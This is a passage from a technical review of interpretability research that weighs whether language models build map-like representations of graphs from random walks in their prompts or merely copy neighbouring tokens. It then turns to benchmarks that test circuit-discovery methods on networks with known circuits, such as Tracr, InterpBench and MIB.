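| Squared distance before mixing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Squared distance after mixing | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |

Neighbours have moved closer together and all other pairs have moved apart. Words two steps apart are a little closer than more distant pairs because they share a neighbour. The distances do not distinguish pairs three steps apart from pairs four steps apart, since one round of mixing reaches only immediate neighbours.

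In this example, the first two principal components nevertheless show the whole ring, with the words in the right order at equal intervals around a circle. They account for 73% of the variance, whereas any two components accounted for only 29% before mixing. Mixing also halves the Dirichlet energy, from 32 to 16, although it involves no search for a low-energy arrangement.

Park and colleagues' theorem also predicts a circle for vectors that minimise the energy, so we can't use the close match between the model's components and the circle's coordinates to distinguish the two explanations.

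Their causal test has the same problem. In the ring of eight, the direction that points towards word 1 in the picture is a weighted sum of the original word vectors, with a weight of 1 for word 1, about 0.7 for each of its neighbours, zero for words two steps away and negative weights for the others. Moving an activation in this direction adds the vectors of word 1 and its neighbours. This could make later layers treat the current word as word 1, or it could directly raise the scores of word 1's neighbours. Neither effect requires any layer to use the coordinates as a position on a map.

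The order of events also fits copying. Previous-token heads act before induction heads and supply the information that induction heads match on, so mixing could bring neighbours' vectors closer together before the whole circuit predicts reliably. Mixing could also explain the weekday result. If the calendar ring is already a large part of the original vectors, adding a little of each new neighbour should leave that ring in the leading components and put the new ring in later ones. But nobody has tested this with ablations, and the weekday prompt uses pairs rather than a continuous walk.

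To look for mixing in individual activations, the post also plots each of the last 200 positions of a walk instead of averaging them by word. When "math" followed "plane", its activation tended to lie between the averages for those two words, and when "math" followed "egg", between the averages for "math" and "egg". The activations therefore carry information about the previous word as well as the current one, as the explanation requires.

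### Why the grid appears late

The post lists several weaknesses in its own account. A real attention head multiplies the previous word's vector by a matrix that keeps only part of the information before adding it, so no single head could carry out the mixing formula exactly. The formula also describes a single step on fixed vectors, but the model's many heads and MLPs transform the vectors repeatedly. The experiments cover only the 4-by-4 grid, where copying is enough to do well.

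The timing is also hard to explain, because previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt but the grid becomes clear only after many words. Averaging over more words can't fully explain the delay, because Park and colleagues made their pictures from only the last 50 words, however long the prompt was.

Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) offer a possible answer in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. Yang and Tanaka also worked on the original study. The theory involves two kinds of convergence. As the prompt grows, each word's vectors converge to a single vector that depends only on the word. The gap at position k is at most a constant divided by √k, so quadrupling the prompt length halves the bound. Meanwhile, each layer again mixes the vectors of neighbouring words.

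Repeated mixing favours patterns that change gradually across the graph. On the ring of eight, a second and third round would raise the share of variance in the first two components from 73% to 96%. Differences between neighbouring words shrink, including many that come from the words' ordinary meanings. The theory gives a reason why the map-like geometry should become clearer with both context and depth, but it does not predict how long the prompt must be.

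It also explains why the edge of the grid was squeezed in the original results. In the theory, a word's neighbours contribute in proportion to how often they occur, which distorts the graph that the model in effect receives. The predicted picture closely resembled the measured one. The theory also explains why the energy falls without reaching zero. When Yang and colleagues separated the energy by component in Llama-3.1-8B, the total fell across layers while the energy in the smoothest components rose. They conclude that the falling energy results from the mixing and does not drive it.

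The theory assumes that each layer attends to some combination of the same word, its neighbours, all words and the first token. These patterns account for more than 70% of attention in the real model, but the theory doesn't explain why training produces them. Induction heads also count as mixing heads, since the words they attend to are neighbours of the current word. The ablations suggest that induction heads matter less for the grid, which remained after the top 32 were removed.

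Yang and colleagues tested one prediction of the theory by replacing 1% of the steps in a walk with jumps to random words. With a long enough prompt, the model predicted no invalid steps. This agrees with the theory, but copying would probably give the same result, because a word that followed "apple" once by accident has far less support than words that followed it dozens of times.

### Walks on two graphs in one prompt

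A prompt that mixes two graphs seems to offer a better test. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that alternated between 100-token stretches of walks on a 4-by-4 grid and on a 16-word ring. They varied the share of text from the ring and concluded that the model both copies from the prompt and infers the underlying graph.

Their first argument concerns how much text the model needs. They fitted curves in which the model starts with a bias against complex graphs, with complexity measured as the number of bits needed to list the edges (96 for the grid and 64 for the ring). The fit gave a penalty for complexity, which they believe copying would not produce. However, with only two graphs, any difference can look like an effect of complexity. The grid has 48 possible steps, counting both directions, and the ring has 32, so each step recurs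 more often on the ring. A copying circuit that strengthens with repetition would also learn the ring sooner.

The model also took longer to learn the grid when more of the prompt came from the ring. Copying would also produce this delay, since such a prompt contains fewer steps on the grid.

Their second argument is that copying would produce a single geometry blending the two graphs. When the grid and the ring used the same 16 words in equal proportions, PCA plots showed both graphs. The researchers describe them as lying in orthogonal subspaces, meaning sets of directions at right angles to each other.

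However, neighbour mixing can produce the reported result. Each word's average would include its neighbours from both graphs. If the two layouts are unrelated, a pattern that changes gradually across the grid looks random on the ring, and vice versa. Mixing strengthens both patterns, so both should appear among the leading components, which are at right angles by construction. Kowalyshyn and colleagues leave measuring the angles between the subspaces and the graphs' own coordinates to future work.

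Their measure of closeness also conflicts with their interpretation. They divide the Dirichlet energy by the overall spread of the vectors, so that shrinking all the vectors does not lower it. They report that, as the prompt grew from 200 to 1,400 tokens, the ring became clearly visible and the geometry changed together with the predictions. But the normalised energy rose from 0.785 to 0.828, which means neighbours moved slightly apart relative to the other words. The rise is smaller than the uncertainty of 0.076, so the safest reading is that the measure shows no improvement. By comparison, one round of mixing on the ring of eight would lower the normalised energy from 1.14 to 0.50.

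#### Moving activations between the graphs

The third argument comes from activation patching. The researchers paired a prompt from one graph with a prompt from the other, both ending in the same word. They copied the residual stream at the final position from the first run into the second, and measured how far the scores moved towards neighbours in the first graph, with 1 meaning a complete switch.

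| Layer | Overall effect | Score difference for unseen edges |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

The near-complete switch at layer 30 is little evidence about graphs, since the patch is so close to the output. The last column is meant to exclude copying, so it covers only neighbours in the first graph whose edge to the current word never occurred in the second prompt. A positive value means the model favours these neighbours over those in the second graph.

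These edges were missing only from the prompt that received the activation. The activation came from a walk on the other graph, and that walk could include them. A 1,400-step walk on the grid would take each of the 48 possible steps about 29 times on average. The induction circuit could therefore retrieve the right neighbours in the first run, and the patch would copy them into the second. Copying also explains why the effect on unseen edges appears only in late layers, after the circuit has retrieved the words.

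Steering is harder to explain this way. Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the average activation in ring prompts from the average in grid prompts and added five times the difference to the activations in new ring prompts. This moved the scores 45% of the way to those in grid prompts. A random vector of the same length moved them 2% of the way, and a vector computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. Because the steering vector is an average over many prompts, it can't contain the neighbours of one particular word.

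The steering vector could still contain information about which words are common. Central words occur more often than corner words on the grid, but all words are equally common on the ring. If the words kept the same places across prompts, adding the vector might raise the scores of central words, which are more often neighbours on the grid. A vector from a grid with the words arranged differently would test this. The steering also had much less effect on edges missing from the prompt, where a general representation of the grid should have been most useful.

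### Steps missing from the prompt

A test can distinguish a map of the graph from copying only if the step it withholds appears nowhere in the text the model reads. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to meeting this condition, using a different model, Gemma-2-27B.

Their simpler experiment used 36 words on a 6-by-6 grid. After up to 1,024 tokens, the model read a five-word walk, no four-word part of which had occurred in the prompt. The model gave valid neighbours much higher scores than other words. It did about equally well when the same five-word walk had occurred once near the start. The researchers take this as a sign that the model was not relying only on copying. But an induction circuit copies one step at a time. The grid has 120 possible steps, so a long prompt contains each eight or nine times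 on average, and one more repetition should make little difference to such a circuit.

In the second experiment, each cell of a 4-by-4 grid had four words, and the generator picked one of them at random whenever the walker landed on that cell. Hosseini and colleagues kept particular pairs of words from neighboring cells out of prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, then tested those pairs. For example, if "dog" and "cat" belong to one cell and "rain" to the next, the walk might contain "cat rain" and "dog" followed by other words from the next cell, but never "dog rain".

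The model predicted the withheld steps 2.2 standard deviations better after a long prompt than after a short one. It predicted them 0.78 standard deviations worse than steps that were not withheld. Exact copying of word pairs can't explain the improvement, because the withheld pairs never appeared in the prompt.

A looser form of copying might explain the model's predictions on withheld steps. The four words in each cell came from the same category, such as animals, food or emotions. An induction head that attends to what followed earlier occurrences of "dog" could also attend to what followed "cat", because the two words have similar vectors from ordinary training. It would then predict the word that followed "cat", which was "rain", without representing the grid. The lower score for withheld steps fits this explanation, though it would also fit a model that combines a map with copying.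 Putting four unrelated words in each cell would be a better test, since the model could then learn that they belong together only from the walk.

Hosseini and colleagues also measured how straight the activations' path is from one word to the next. They found straighter paths after longer prompts, including for withheld steps, and suggest that the straightening makes the next word easier to predict.

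Neighbour mixing explains some of the straightening but not why it grows. If four different words in a row have vectors at right angles to each other, the path through them turns by 120 degrees at each word without mixing. If each position also contains the previous word's vector at full strength, the turn falls to 90 degrees. This happens as soon as the previous-token heads act, so it doesn't explain why the path becomes straighter over hundreds of words or why the grid appears late. The researchers made no causal interventions, so they can't tell whether the straightening helps the model predict.

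### Removing the directions that show the grid

The most direct way to test whether the map-like geometry matters is to remove it. jackransome's replication on Llama-3.1-8B, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, first checked whether different prompts produce the geometry along the same directions. They did when the words and their places stayed the same, but the directions were barely related when the same words moved to new places.

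Neighbour mixing predicts this, as the replication acknowledges, because rearranging the words gives each one new neighbours, which changes what the heads mix into it. A general-purpose map would have kept the same directions for "left–right" and "up–down".

The next step was to keep the layout fixed, find three directions that captured most of the picture across ten walks, and remove them from the residual stream. The table shows the average probability on valid neighbours over ten new prompts of 1,500 tokens:

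| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% |
| Three random directions | 89.7% |
| Three directions that show the grid | 69.5% |
| Top 32 copying heads | 28% |
| The 32 heads and the three directions | 20% |

Chance is 18.8% by this study's calculation. jackransome concludes that copying heads account for most of the model's performance, but that the geometry is a significant part of how they contribute.

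The experiment does show that the model uses information in these directions. This result is compatible with neighbour mixing, in which the directions are combinations of the words' own vectors. Removing the directions makes words harder to tell apart, and an induction circuit has to recognise the current word and match it to earlier ones. Accuracy could therefore fall even if the model did not use the words' grid arrangement.

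Removing three random directions is a weak control, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions they contain very little of what distinguishes the words. Removing later principal components with a similar amount of variance would be a fairer comparison. If that did less damage, it would suggest that the gradual, map-like patterns matter in particular.

Even then, the model might use those patterns only to recognise words. A stronger test would change how the words are arranged in the activations while keeping each word equally recognisable, and check whether the predictions follow the new arrangement. Another would give the model a task it can't solve by copying the next word, as Lepori and colleagues did with a second task on the same graph.

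## Whether a model can use a graph it has read in its prompt

A model can continue a random walk by copying, so doing this well does not show that it can use a map of the graph. A better test is to ask a different question about the same graph, such as which word lies two steps below "apple". Lepori and colleagues did this to find out whether the map-like geometry affects the model's answers outside the walk that produced it.

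They tested OLMo 2 13B and three sizes of Gemma 3, all open models. The words lay on 4-by-4 or 5-by-5 grids, or on lines of 16 or 25 words. The words' vectors generally came to match the layout as the prompt grew, although in some cases the match appeared early and then faded.

### The same walk in a message and in a reply

Chat models read a conversation as a series of turns, separated by special tokens. In one condition, Lepori and colleagues wrote the walk as the start of the model's reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, they put the walk in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply.

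The models reliably named a valid neighbour when continuing a walk in their own reply, but they struggled when the walk was in the user's message. The geometry of their representations was about equally clear in both conditions, and longer walks did not help. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the models largely fail to use these representations later.

More specifically, the failure may lie in an extra retrieval step, because the induction circuit works from the current word. If the walk ends in "drum" and the model continues at once, the current word is "drum". If the reply starts a few formatting tokens later, the model must first retrieve "drum" from the message. Even if this step explains the failure, the geometry did not make up for the interrupted copying.

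### Two steps down

The second test, which Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modelling, adds a rule that the model has to infer from examples. Take the nine-word grid again:

```
apple    lamp     river
coat     drum     stone
bread    glass    horse
```

After the walk, the prompt gives the pairs "apple, bread" and "lamp, glass", and then "river". The rule is "two steps down", so the answer is "horse". The walk never goes directly from "river" to "horse", so the model can't find the answer by copying a single step.

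All four models did poorly. Their best results, about 40%, were on the 4-by-4 grid for both "one step down" and "two steps down". For the one-step rule, guessing a word that had appeared next to the query word in the walk would score 33% on the 4-by-4 grid, 31% on the 5-by-5 grid, and 52–53% on the lines.

Guessing a neighbour never works for the two-step rule, but a model can narrow the options by ruling out words already shown in pairs. On a 4-by-4 grid, the rule links the 16 words in eight separate pairs. The prompt shows six of these pairs and the first word of a seventh, so only three words could be the answer. A model that chose among them at random would also score 33%, so a score of 40% is little evidence that a model used the grid.

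To test whether the models had failed because they could not work out the rule, Lepori and colleagues stated each word's coordinates in the prompt instead of giving a walk. Accuracy rose substantially, and some models scored above 75% on the 4-by-4 grid, so the main difficulty was getting a usable layout from the walk.

Lepori and colleagues also compared the words' vectors in the walk with those of the same words in the examples. Neighbouring words had less similar vectors in the examples than in the walk, as measured by normalised Dirichlet energy. They take this to suggest that the model was not applying the learned layout to the examples. Neighbour mixing also predicts this drop in similarity, because words in the examples, unlike those in the walk, do not follow a randomly chosen neighbour.

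Giving the models more help of the same kind made little difference. In one version, they still performed poorly when the prompt contained three rounds of a 500-word walk and three examples, all with the same words in the same places.

Hosseini and colleagues found a related difference between continuing a sequence and answering questions. The path of the activations straightened over long walks. In prompts that asked for the capitals of countries, the path became straighter with more examples over the formatting between question and answer, but not over the answer itself. They suggest that the model uses different mechanisms for the two kinds of task, but they did not test this causally.

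The geometry a model forms while reading a prompt can matter for how it answers questions. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B name objects from their descriptions. They found a set of directions, shared by the middle and late layers, in which the arrangement of concepts became more stable with more examples. Corrupting the descriptions in the examples lowered performance, and restoring the original activations in these directions alone, at about layer 40 of 80, recovered about 91% of the loss. But the model already knew these objects from training, whereas the positions of words on a hidden grid are arbitrary.

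### Reasoning models on hidden grids

Models that write out their reasoning could use a graph in another way, by listing which words occur together, drawing the grid in text, and reading off the answer. Lepori and colleagues tested four such models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5). Each prompt contained a walk of 1,500 words or, for lines, 1,500 pairs of neighbours.

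These models did better than the open ones on lines, where some had moderate success with the one-step and two-step rules. Their accuracy on these rules collapsed on grids, but all except Gemini 2.5 Flash were good at naming a valid next word in the walk, especially on grids. Copying would explain this, since it helps a model name the next word but not apply the two-step rule.

When the prompt stated the layout, both Gemini models reached ceiling accuracy, so they could apply the rule. Lepori and colleagues also asked them to describe the structure behind a walk, and accepted any answer that mentioned a grid of the right size. The models usually passed. A model could pass without placing any word correctly, so the models may have recognised the grid more often than they could reconstruct it. Telling them the size of the grid, and that the examples map one position to another, improved their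 accuracy on the rule but did not make it perfect.

Written reasoning did not always help. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often lowered its accuracy, but turning reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes raised accuracy sharply, most of all for predicting the next word on lines.

Newer models still have difficulty building maps in related tasks. *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026) reports a visual navigation test with 346 episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 15.6% of them with or without a map it had built itself, and in 85.3% with the true map. Three other models did benefit from their own maps. In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026), models explore small mazes through text. In a few runs, GPT-5.5 solved about 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 40%. Both tasks also require the model to choose a series of moves, so they are only loosely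 comparable to answering one question about a hidden grid.

### Demonstrations from other worlds

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) improved performance on the hidden-grid task by changing only the prompt. They added up to 32 demonstrations before the question. Each is a solved problem, with a walk, examples of the two-step rule, a query and its answer. The demonstrations use the same layout as the question but put different words in the cells, so the answers can't be copied from one problem to the next. Matsutani and colleagues call each arrangement of words a world.

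They used five layouts: three rectangular grids, a triangular grid, and a torus (a grid whose opposite edges join). The walks were only 48 to 80 words long. To block another shortcut, they left out questions whose answer came exactly two words before or after the query word in the walk.

Demonstrations raised accuracy in all nine models tested. In three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, they raised accuracy on every layout, though the gains levelled off as more were added. Even demonstrations from different layouts helped these models. GPT-6.1 Terra had the strongest reported result, exceeding 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations even though its written reasoning was switched off.

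Some of this gain does not depend on the graph. As in the earlier experiment, the examples on a 4-by-4 grid leave three possible answers, and demonstrations can teach a model to choose a word it has not yet seen in a pair. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the words of the final walk, which destroys information about neighbours, the Qwen3 models did almost as well. They conclude that this elimination accounts for a large part of the improvement.

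That is only part of the explanation, because among answers that fell within the three remaining words, accuracy was above the 33% expected from guessing and was higher with demonstrations than without. The improvement with demonstrations was modest for Llama-3.2-3B and substantial for GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus. Shuffling the walk also clearly reduced the accuracy of these three larger models, so they were using its word order.

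The Qwen3 models did much worse when the demonstrations contained only walks, only examples of the rule, or walks followed by examples with random answers.

### The same graph in different directions

Matsutani and colleagues next examined whether demonstrations give the model a better representation of the graph. They trained a probe to tell whether two words are neighbours. It reduces the average vector h for each word to a few coordinates, z = Wᵀh, and estimates the probability that words u and v are neighbours as

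p(u, v) = σ(β − ‖z_u − z_v‖²)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets W and β. The probe uses four coordinates for the torus and two for the other layouts. Its score is the chance that it rates a random pair of neighbours above a random pair of other words, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on the 4-by-4 grid. Overlap compares the sets of directions that two probes read, and ranges from 0 if the sets are perpendicular to 1 if they are identical.

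| Layer | Score, no demonstrations | Score, 16 demonstrations | Overlap, 0 and 16 | Overlap, 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 36 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.88 |

The probe scores hardly changed, so the gain in accuracy did not come from the graph becoming easier to decode. But in the later layers, adding demonstrations to the prompt largely changed the directions from which the probes decoded the graph. Going from 16 to 32 demonstrations changed them much less.

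Matsutani and colleagues describe the average shift in the activations as nearly orthogonal to the directions that hold the graph. That alone is weak evidence that the graph's representation moved, because almost any vector in a 2,560-dimensional space is nearly orthogonal to a given plane. The low overlap is better evidence. The move was still only partial. On layer 36 activations from prompts with 16 demonstrations, a probe trained on prompts without demonstrations scored 0.66, compared with 0.74 for a probe trained on prompts with 16.

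The scores are also limited evidence of a map, because much of the probe's success could come from mixing between neighbours. Matsutani and colleagues used random vectors as a baseline, which score about 0.5. But if the words start with unrelated vectors, mixing each word's vector once with those of its neighbours on a 4-by-4 grid would give a score of about 0.66, even when the vectors are read through two randomly chosen directions.

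Demonstrations also made the model's representations of neighbouring words more similar within the examples of the rule, reversing some of the loss that Lepori and colleagues had observed. When the model produced its answer, its middle and later layers attended relatively more to the walk and less to the examples. Both changes would be expected if the model had begun to use the walk, but neither shows that it reads the graph from the probed directions.

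### Erasing the graph

To test that, Matsutani and colleagues erased the probed directions from the vectors of the words in the final walk. They repeated this 20 times, training a new probe after each round to find what remained. As a control, they erased equally large components in random directions. The table shows how much each kind of erasure lowered the log probability of the correct answer on the 4-by-4 grid:

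| Model | Graph, no demonstrations | Random, no demonstrations | Graph, 16 demonstrations | Random, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

A reduction of 0.106 means the probability fell by about 10%. Matsutani and colleagues subtract the damage caused by random erasure from the damage caused by erasing the graph. Demonstrations increased this difference in all 15 combinations of the three models and five layouts, and the increase was statistically significant in 12. They conclude that demonstrations lead the model to use the graph more, though still only partially.

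The individual figures make that conclusion less secure. Adding demonstrations reduced the damage from random erasure in all 15 cases, but increased the damage from erasing the graph in only eight. Much of the change in the difference between the two therefore comes from the model tolerating random disturbances better. Even with 16 demonstrations, erasing the graph did more damage than random erasure in only nine of the 15 cases. This weakens the argument that the graph must have become more important because the model was still sensitive to losing it while tolerating other losses better.

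The erasure was also incomplete. In Qwen3-4B with 16 demonstrations, it only lowered the probe's score at layer 20 from 0.76 to 0.68, so the small effects do not rule out a larger role for the graph.

### ARC puzzles, websites and Othello

Matsutani and colleagues tried the same kind of prompt on three other tasks, and performance improved with demonstrations on each:

- **ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2:** the model sees pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a rule and applies the rule to a new grid. The demonstrations are puzzles with other rules.
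- **Mind2Web:** the model chooses the next action on a website. The demonstrations come from other websites.
- **Othello:** the model reads a list of moves and names a legal next move. The demonstrations are other games.

These results show that the prompt format helps on a wider range of tasks, but not that it works through the same mechanism. The researchers did not probe for or erase world representations in these tasks, and the model could have improved in simpler ways. For example, the Othello prompt did not name the game, so demonstrations could teach the model to avoid squares that had already appeared. A random empty square is a legal move 41% of the time, compared with 16% for a random square from the whole board.

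The ARC results also use a lenient measure, the share of cells with the right colour, because the models rarely solved a whole puzzle. Copying the input grid scores 51% on ARC-AGI-1 and 57% on ARC-AGI-2. Demonstrations could raise a model's score by teaching it the right output format or grid size.

### Having a map and using it

Given these results, it is too strong to say either that the model has the map or that it cannot use it. Researchers have found that neighbouring words have similar vectors in the model's activations. A map in the ordinary sense would also keep directions consistent, so that "down" means the same thing from every cell, and the two-step rule depends on this. A model could have the similarities without such a map, and its failure on the rule would then be unsurprising.

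It is too strong to say that a model cannot use the graph, because the same model with the same weights answers the same final question better after demonstrations, and elimination explains only part of the gain in the larger models. The earlier failures therefore reflect the prompt as well as the model. This is consistent with Lepori and colleagues' definition, under which a representation is inert only with respect to a particular context. Continuing the walk is a different context, and jackransome found that removing the directions that show the grid lowered accuracy on that task. Beckmann and colleagues also showed with the taxi model that poor performance does not imply a poor map.

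It remains unclear whether demonstrations make the model use a map or improve its use of the walk in some other way. Erasing those directions can't settle this, because it also removes whatever else they contain. A more direct test would swap the positions of two words in the activations without changing the prompt. If the model uses a map to apply "two steps down", its answer should change to the word two steps below the new position. Similarly, edits to Othello-GPT's internal board changed which moves it predicted.

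## Checking interpretability methods on networks with known answers

If a probe or an ablation gives a misleading result in an ordinary network, researchers may never find out, because they don't know what the network computes. Even for small networks that multiply permutations, three teams described three different algorithms. Researchers can check the methods more directly on networks built to carry out a chosen algorithm.

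### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs use RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. This one computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
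frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it isn't. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input "x a c x", the steps are:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight on each selected position | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
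| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr traces the program into a graph of steps and lists the values each step can produce. Steps that treat each position separately, such as the first line, become MLPs, and steps that move information between positions become attention heads. Tracr then assigns these blocks to layers and gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, orthogonal to those of the other variables. For this program, the stream has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one each for is_x and frac_prevs.

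Because the program is known, we can see how a method could go wrong. A linear probe for "x" would succeed on the input vectors, before the network has computed is_x, because they already encode the token's identity. But the attention head that computes the fraction reads only is_x, so the probe would accurately detect "x" in a representation that the head doesn't read.

Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and they don't use superposition, which means storing more features than the network has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The fraction program still worked with six dimensions instead of 14.

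A network compiled from a program that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy after compression, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The compiled network used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, whereas the compressed one seemed to encode the position as a single quantity. The program therefore no longer described exactly what the network computed internally.

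### Training a network to contain a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained the 86 small transformers in *InterpBench* to have known circuits, instead of compiling them. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a Tracr program. The other contains a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers had described in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "After Ana and Tom left the office, Tom sent an email to" with "Ana".

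The training method builds on activation patching. The researchers assign each step of the program to a component of the network. They run the program on one input, replace the result of one step with its value from a second input, and make the same swap in the corresponding component of the network. In the fraction program, for example, they might run "x a c x" with is_x taken from "a a a a". The program then outputs zero everywhere, and training penalises the network if its output differs.

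With this alone, components with no assigned step can still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also patch those components during training and penalise any departure from the right answer. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of patch gave the required result on all validation inputs. In networks trained without the second penalty, components outside the intended circuit often affected the output.

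The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinarily trained network. For one task, the new network's weight distribution diverged from that of an ordinarily trained network by 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled network.

These circuits are also imperfect as ground truth. Replacing any one component outside the circuit with its average activation had almost no effect, but setting it to zero (zero ablation) sometimes had a large effect, and in one network it could change every output. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean the circuits are not entirely correct, but they add that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable. When everything outside the circuit was replaced with averages at the same time, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%.

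### How circuit-discovery methods score

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 networks to compare methods that search for circuits automatically:

- **ACDC** works backwards from the output, patches each connection between components, and drops it if the output hardly changes.
- **Edge attribution patching (EAP)** uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every connection at once.
- **EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG)** improves the estimate by combining gradients from several intermediate points.
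- **Subnetwork probing** trains a mask that keeps as few components as possible while preserving the output. An edge version masks connections instead.

Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. ACDC did best overall, though its lead over EAP-IG was not statistically significant. Plain EAP did worst. A randomly picked ACDC score from the 16 networks is higher than a randomly picked EAP score about 91% of the time.

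ACDC also clearly beat the original form of subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). Knowing the circuit let researchers distinguish the two methods, which had seemed about equally good in an earlier comparison that used circuits people had identified by hand.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, ran a wider set of methods on a network with a known circuit for indirect object identification, and on ordinary language models. For the latter, nobody knows the true circuit, so they measured faithfulness, or how much of the model's behaviour the circuit preserves:

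f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference in logits between the right answer and the answer to a contrasting prompt. N is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit patched, and ∅ is the model with everything patched. A faithful circuit has f = 1. The last column below gives the average distance of f from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so lower is better.

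| Method | Known circuit: score | GPT-2 small: distance from faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Exact patching found the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but did worse than random choice at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues note that they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also tests connections one at a time, so it may discard both connections when two carry the same information.

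The ranking also differs from that of Gupta and colleagues, since plain EAP does about as well here as one form of EAP-IG, but this comparison uses only one small network. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. Combining several methods worked particularly well for finding circuits, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

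Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuit in such simple networks will not give faithful results in the largest language models. This is usually reasonable, because the task is clean, the network is small, and a failure can't be due to researchers being wrong about the correct circuit. But a failure is weaker evidence against a method if it was caused by a peculiarity of the test network. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks to satisfy every patch perfectly. This could explain why EAP, which relies on gradients, did so badly.

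Success on these networks is weaker evidence than failure. Each network performs only one task, so a component is either part of the circuit or does almost nothing. In a language model, the same component may contribute to many tasks, and features may overlap. A method could pass by relying on the test network's simple structure, for example by reading individual coordinates in a compiled network. Lindner and colleagues therefore describe such tests as "a minimum bar".

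### Whether faithfulness picks the better circuit

A search method is limited by the score it tries to improve. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether faithfulness can favour the worse of two circuits when both are already available. The tests used ten InterpBench networks and four tasks for which earlier researchers had described circuits in pretrained models. Each test compared circuits of the same size, so neither had the advantage of keeping more of the model.

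They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts, by how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. They measured behaviour on 100 other prompts, in most tasks as the share of answers on which the circuit and the full model agreed. In the behavioural test, signals from outside the circuit always came from other prompts. A pair of circuits is "misranked" if the one that scores higher on faithfulness does worse on behaviour.

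The researchers first made circuits by hand, swapping some components of a known or published circuit for others. Misranking occurred in all 14 tasks, in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs of edited circuits. They then compared circuits that the discovery methods had produced. The table shows the share of misranked pairs when the faithfulness test used signals from other prompts and when it used zeros:

| Method | Pretrained: other prompts | Pretrained: zeros | InterpBench: other prompts | InterpBench: zeros |
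|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 44.1% | 7.2% | 29.5% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 37.6% | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 39.9% | 8.4% | 51.9% |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 42.9% | 16.2% | 38.9% |

Most of these mistakes were small when the replacement signals came from other prompts. On the pretrained models, the preferred circuit's behavioural score was lower by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the method. The researchers tested each prompt with three sets of replacement signals, so for a task with one answer per prompt, one percentage point is three answers out of 300. Some of these pairs may be misranked by chance.

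Other ranking mistakes were larger. Among the hand-edited circuits for the pretrained models, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs differed by at least five points. On a task about completing a range of years, ranking by faithfulness with zeros put 53.4% of pairs in the wrong order, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

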